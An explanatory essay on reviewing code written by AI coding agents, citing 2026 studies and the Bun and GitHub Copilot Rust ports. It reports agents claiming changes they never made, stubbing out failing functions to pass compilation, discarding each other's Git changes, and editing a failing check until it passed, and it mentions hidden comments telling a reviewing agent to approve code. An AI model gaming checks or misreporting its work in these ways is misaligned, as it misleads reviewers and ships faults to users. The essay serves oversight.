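A reviewer who is short of time may rely on the agent's description of its changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 descriptions with a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions changed, and the third checks whether its wording suits the type of task. The 406 descriptions (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as clear mismatches.

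In a sample of 600 that two researchers labelled by hand, the score found 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

The researchers also classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, or roughly 196 cases, the pull request description claimed changes that the code did not contain. In another 22%, the description left out significant changes.

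Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80% of the others. They may have rejected the mismatched requests because they noticed the false claims, but many of these requests were probably unfinished. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and projects merged 3.4% of those 234. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains changes and to look for placeholder text.

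On a long run, changes missing from the description are probably more dangerous than changes that are listed but were never made. A reviewer who looks for a listed change will find that it's missing, but an unlisted change could be anywhere in thousands of lines.

### Whether thinner review does harm

Agents' code needs somewhat more repair than people's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in a merged one within 30 days. They found fixes for 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. A language model identified most of the fixes, and a person who checked a sample of them confirmed about 90%.

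That doesn't show that careless review caused the difference. Across all repositories, agents' merges that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments and reviews. But within a single repository, a merge with ten times as many comments and reviews had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. Extra review surely doesn't create faults. Difficult changes attract more discussion and also break more often, which hides any benefit of the discussion. Thin review may also leave faults undiscovered, so they are never fixed or counted.

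Another approach is to measure how long merged code lasts before someone changes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that developers changed its code sooner than human code. When the analysis accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together, only three comparisons still showed this. Rahman and colleagues also repeated five published study designs, and each gave a different result after a single change of method.

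Code can last a long time without being good. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files written by agents were maintained less often, but warned that developers may avoid them because they are hard to understand. These measures also don't distinguish full reversals from ordinary edits, so they can't show how often teams discard agents' work.

Some faults appear only in a later task. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent asked to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, a newer version of its programming language. Its change passed the tests for that task. The next task was to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. An agent that started from the human developer's version solved it. When an agent started from the earlier agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed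 in code unrelated to weekdays, because the earlier agent had repaired only the parts that the first tests used.

A reviewer might have caught this by asking whether the change covered the whole library, a question that a passing test suite would not have prompted. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used an automatic code checker on 1,210 bug fixes by agents and likewise concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

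### What a team stops understanding

Reviews also spread knowledge, because the reviewer learns how a new part of the system works and the author has to explain why it works that way. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists things reviewers want to know besides whether the code is correct, such as why the change is necessary and whether another solution would be better. A human author can answer those questions months later, but an agent's session may be gone by then, and an agent in a new session can only guess from the code and any surviving notes.

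Reviews by other agents don't replace this exchange. Estes and colleagues report that in the analysis of 278,790 conversations, more than 95% of agents' comments were about code defects or improvements, while people also helped one another understand the changes.

Developers use the term "comprehension debt" for the resulting gap, in which a team owns code that none of its members understands. Agarwal and colleagues used a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how this debt grows. In their theory, when agents produce a lot of code, reviewers check it less thoroughly, so they learn less about the system and become worse at reviewing the next change. The theory describes practitioners' beliefs, and nobody has yet measured how strong this feedback loop is.

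Repairs by agents could widen the gap. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed it, so fewer people learned the code by repairing it. But in Rahman and colleagues' data, people made most of the later changes to agents' code when all kinds of changes were counted, so someone eventually has to work on code they never had to understand before.

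This matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a shop finds a pricing error two months after an agent migrated its database, and the old and new tables disagree. The session log shows which command wrote each price, and the team can restore either table from a backup. But someone still has to decide which prices were right, which requires knowing what the migration was meant to do. If the reviewer only skimmed the migration, the team may restore the wrong table.

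## Ways to review work that nobody watched

Even a reviewer who never skims can't keep up with agents on a large job. In May 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, not counting comments. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, that much code takes

535,000 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours,

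or 33 working weeks. The port took 11 days.

The reading speed is an assumption, but a reviewer who read four times as fast would still need more than eight weeks. The actual job was also larger, because the merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 63 weeks to read at 400 lines an hour. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a reviewer would need more than three hours to read one minute's output. Teams that accept work on this scale have to choose what people read and find other ways to check the rest.

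### How the Bun and GitHub teams checked their rewrites

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so this is a company's account of its own model.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run against both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Before merging the port, Sumner waited for every test to pass on all six supported platforms and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

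Agents also reviewed one another's code. One Claude wrote each piece, and at least two others, working in separate contexts and without seeing the writer's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs, and then released the pipe's memory. The library closes pipes a moment after the call and releases the memory itself, so it would have used memory that was no longer valid and then released it again. A reviewer spotted the problem, although the code had compiled without errors.

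Sumner read much of the new code side by side with the old, but spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a folder began running Git commands that hid or discarded one another's changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid every Git command except committing a specific file. Later, when the task was to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within hours.

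GitHub ported the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, gives the length of the result as 800,000 lines, which would take 50 weeks to read at 400 lines an hour. The port took about 14.5 weeks. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Stephen Toub led the port and teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all of the code.

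Bun's team switched everything at once because Sumner expected a gradual port to require a lot of temporary code. GitHub's engineers instead replaced one component per pull request and published 135 releases along the way, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Each release therefore contained only a little new Rust code, which makes it easier to find the change that caused a fault. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which the team checked with automated tests and human review.

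Both teams could check so much code without reading it all because they already had a working program. For any input, the old version shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex makes this point too, but warns that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. When an agent spends three days building a new feature, there is no old version, so the reviewer has to work out the right behaviour. A database migration is closer to a rewrite, because the reviewer can still compare the new tables with the old ones.

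### Five ways to reduce the reading

| Method | What goes in | What the reviewer sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small separable changes | The agent's work, divided by purpose | One change with its own tests | Faults that appear only when changes combine |
| Tests the agent can't edit | The finished program and a fixed test suite | The tests that failed | Behaviour that no test covers |
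| Comparison with the old program | The same inputs for both versions | The inputs that gave different outputs | Rare inputs, and old faults copied into the new version |
| Review ranked by consequence | The changes, sorted by how much harm a fault could do | The riskiest code | Serious faults in code that looks harmless |
| Gradual release with automatic reversal | The new version and a small share of real use | Error rates for both versions | Rare faults, and wrong results that cause no error |

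**Small, separable changes** let a reviewer judge or reject one component without understanding the rest. Separable changes can still be large. GitHub's 128 pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines of new code each, or nearly 16 hours of reading. On a long run, the agent should open a pull request whenever it finishes a part, because it is much harder to untangle three days of mixed changes later. The reviewer also has to check how the parts work together. If one change rounds every price and another rounds the invoice total, both may pass their own tests while some invoices come out a cent wrong.

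**Tests the agent can't edit.** The empty stand-ins in the Bun port show how an agent can pass a check, in this case compilation, without doing the work. A fixed test suite is harder to pass this way, but Bun's still missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and then broke, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a check whose expression also added a file to a list. Rust leaves this kind of check out of release builds to save time, so the list stopped updating in those builds. Debug builds, which programmers use while developing, worked correctly. Tests should therefore run on the same build that users will get.

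**Comparison with the old program.** The developer of the web browser Ladybird used agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust over two weeks, and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. The developer's account, quoted in Willison (2026), describes hundreds of small prompts and a person deciding what to port and in what order.

The shop in earlier examples could use the same method. A team could run the old and new price calculations on 200,000 past orders and list those where the results differ. If 60 differ, a person can examine each one. During the comparison, the harness must block the new version's payments and emails, or the shop may charge customers twice.

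Comparing a port with the original program covers only the inputs that someone tries. The Bun port contained a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Both versions would have behaved the same on a small project, but some real projects were large enough to reach the new limit. Reaching it also exposed an error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

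**Reviewers can start with the code where mistakes would do the most harm.** Rust requires programmers to mark code as "unsafe" where the compiler can't guarantee that it uses memory correctly. When Sumner wrote about the port, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in such blocks. One person could feasibly read them in about 68 hours. But Sumner reports that most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages and behaved differently, so someone who read only the unsafe blocks would probably have missed many of them. In a business program, the team could also prioritize code that moves money, deletes data or changes access rights.

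**Gradual release with automatic reversal.** After merging the port, Bun's team offered it as a test version before releasing it officially. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it on June 17. In July, Willison confirmed the switch by finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files inside a copy of Claude Code.

A system with automatic reversal sends a small share of requests to the new version and switches them back to the old one if too many fail. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, sends 1% of them to the new version, and normally fails on one request in 1,000. The new version would have about ten ordinary failures a day. A fault that broke one request in 50 would add 200 more, which the system could detect within an hour, but a fault that broke one in 10,000 would add only one, which nobody could distinguish from the usual ten.

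Reversing the release also restores only the program. It doesn't undo the data the new version wrote or the invoices it sent. The old version may not be able to read data that the new one saved in a different format, so the team should keep the old format until the gradual release is over.

### What the agent's trajectory can tell a reviewer

These methods mostly examine the result. A reviewer could also use the trajectory (the sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results), but a long run produces far too much to read. Estes and colleagues propose "trajectory-enriched" code review, in which a program extracts the parts that answer reviewers' questions and adds a short summary to the pull request.

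They started with seven needs that an earlier study had found in 900 review discussions, then added four that come up in research on AI-written code (the last four rows below).

| What the reviewer needs to know | What the trajectory offers |
|---|---|
| Whether another solution would be better | Edits the agent tried and reversed, with the checks that followed |
| Whether they have understood the change correctly | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit that it kept |
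| Why the agent made the change this way | The same stated reasoning |
| How the change fits the surrounding code | Files the agent read but didn't change, and search results it never opened |
| Whether the change is necessary | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit |
| Who has the specialist knowledge to judge it | Nothing |
| Whether to split the change | Edits grouped by purpose, and files that serve no part of the task |
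| How the agent verified the change | Checks after the last edit, their results, and who wrote them |
| What else it affects, and whether it is complete | Whether the agent looked for other uses of the changed code, and requirements it never acted on |
| Whether the description matches the code | Claims in the agent's final message, compared with recorded events |
| Where the change came from | The agent, the model and the task prompt |

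Estes and colleagues judge that a reviewer can answer only the last of these questions directly from a trajectory. The trajectory can't show who has specialist knowledge. It gives partial evidence about alternatives, reasons, context, necessity, splitting, verification, effects and the description, which the reviewer still has to interpret. For example, a recorded test pass doesn't show that the test used the changed code.

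The program builds the summary by numbering every step the agent took and sorting them into types such as searches, edits, reversed edits and test runs. Each item in the summary cites the steps it came from. A separate checker confirms that those steps exist and contain the quoted text, command or file path, but it may not be able to confirm that they support the item's conclusion. The summary labels the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation and takes test results from the tools' recorded output. Passwords and internal addresses must be removed before anyone posts the summary.

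The paper's worked example uses a recorded run in which the agent OpenHands handled issue 350 of `ec2-metadata`, an open-source library. The example maps selected events from that run to a proposed comment on the pull request, with numbers that refer to messages in the recording. A reviewer who doubts an item can go straight to the message behind it.

The invented example below shows such a summary for the shop's rounding change. In the pull request description, the agent wrote only that it had fixed the rounding and that all tests passed.

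| Item | Steps | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own tests passed after the last edit | 4,118 | Recorded result |
| A check of the price total failed, then passed after the agent edited the check | 3,960, 4,044, 4,051 | Recorded result |
| "Rounding down matches the old behaviour" | 3,702 | Agent's explanation |
| A search found nine uses of the rounding function, and the agent opened four | 3,655–3,671 | Recorded result |

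The description is true, but the summary gives the reviewer three things to investigate: the edited check, the claim about the old behaviour and the five uses that the agent never opened. Investigating them may take half an hour, while finding them in a log of 12,960 tool calls could take days.

Nobody has tested whether such summaries help reviewers. Estes and colleagues plan to give people the code changes alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted summary, and to measure how often each group approves incorrect code. This is a sensible main measure because a summary could save time and raise confidence while making people less likely to notice faults.

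Estes and colleagues cite work showing that an agent's reasoning can mislead models that use its trajectory to judge code. They also cite *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), in which giving a reviewing model the full trajectory did not produce the best balance between catching incorrect changes and rejecting correct ones. A selective summary might avoid the problem with full trajectories, but any quotes from the agent could still mislead the reviewer, even if they are labeled.

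### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes a more radical answer to the shortage of reading time: letting agents do most of the reviewing. Monperrus argues that agents can serve four purposes of code review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing a team's conventions, spreading knowledge, and keeping people aware of changes. They can examine the whole project and its history instead of only the changed lines, run the tests, fix what they find, and write explanations for anyone who asks.

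Monperrus also argues that requiring people to approve code written by agents is a dead end. Reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests because careful review takes too much effort, and the review queue grows as agents write faster. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. As agents catch more defects, people have fewer left to find, but their time costs as much as before.

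Under this proposal, an independent agent would review every change. People would step in when the agent reported uncertainty or when a change crossed a set risk threshold. They would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

The calculation at the start of this section supports Monperrus's point about capacity. The claim that human approval offers weak protection also has some support. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, for example, an automatic reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than paid testers did. But recognising a dangerous command is easier than finding a subtle fault in thousands of lines of code.

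*The End of Code Review* has much less evidence that agents are good at that harder job. It reports no experiments and relies partly on agents' success at fixing software bugs on a standard benchmark. That success shows that agents can write changes that pass tests, but a reviewer has to find what is wrong with a change that already passes. The two studies it cites for review quality date from 2022 and 2023, so they show little about whether current models review well.

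More recent results, both cited by Estes and colleagues, are mixed. Zhong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests and found that teams reached decisions faster with some ways of using agents in reviews, but the reviews were no better. In *SWE-Review* (2026), agents trained to explore the project outperformed reviewers that received only a fixed selection of code, which suggests that how much an agent reviewer can inspect matters.

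#### Errors that the author and reviewer share

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own typical mistakes. Monperrus acknowledges this and recommends several independent reviewers, perhaps based on different models, and specialised security reviewers. How much this helps depends on how often the reviewers miss the same faults.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss

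0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose that 15% of all faults are of a kind that neither reviewer ever notices. To miss 20% overall, each must miss 5 of the other 85 in every 100, or about 5.9% of them. Together they then miss

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153, or about 15%.

Adding the second reviewer barely helps in that case, and a third or fourth would help even less.

These miss rates are assumptions, and neither *The End of Code Review* nor Sumner's account measures the overlap. The Bun port shows that a model can find real faults in code written by another copy of itself, as it did with the pipe. But 19 regressions still got through, even though at least two Claude reviewers checked every line. Those might reflect shared blind spots, or they might be faults that almost any reviewer would miss. Nobody can calculate the reviewers' miss rate without a count of the faults they caught.

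A team can measure how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting known faults in copies of its code. If each reviewer independently misses 10 of 50 planted faults, both will miss the same 2 on average. If they both miss the same 9, the second reviewer adds little, catching only one fault that the first missed. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the measured miss rates will probably be too low, but the overlap would still be informative.

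#### Sensitivity to the review prompt

Estes and colleagues cite research by Kudum and colleagues (2026) and by Jin and Chen (2026) as showing that a model's decision can change with the stated approval policy or the wording of the prompt. That is hard to reconcile with Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic. Hosted models can also give different answers to identical prompts.

Sumner used this sensitivity to change the reviewers' behaviour with one sentence about long comments. But a careless edit could just as easily make every reviewer more lenient at once. Human reviewers differ from one another, so their standards are less likely to all slip at the same time. A team that relies on agent reviewers should therefore keep the review prompt under version control, prevent the writing agent from seeing or editing it, and rerun the planted-fault test after each change.

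Someone could also hide an instruction in the code under review, such as in a comment or a variable name, that tells the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers don't have this weakness.

#### What people would still review

Explanations on demand may not replace what people learn by reviewing, because people have to ask for them. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose the informal conversations where they share this knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. Nobody has shown that these would be enough when agents write most of the code.

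The proposal also depends on how changes are selected for human review. An agent that misreads a change, as Craig's agent misread the junctions, has no uncertainty to report. Fixed rules about what a change can affect are safer than the agent's own sense of risk. For example, a person could review every change that deletes data, moves money or widens access, plus a random sample of the changes that the agents approved. If those three kinds of change made up 5% of a 535,000-line port, reading them would take about 67 hours, or less than a week for two people.
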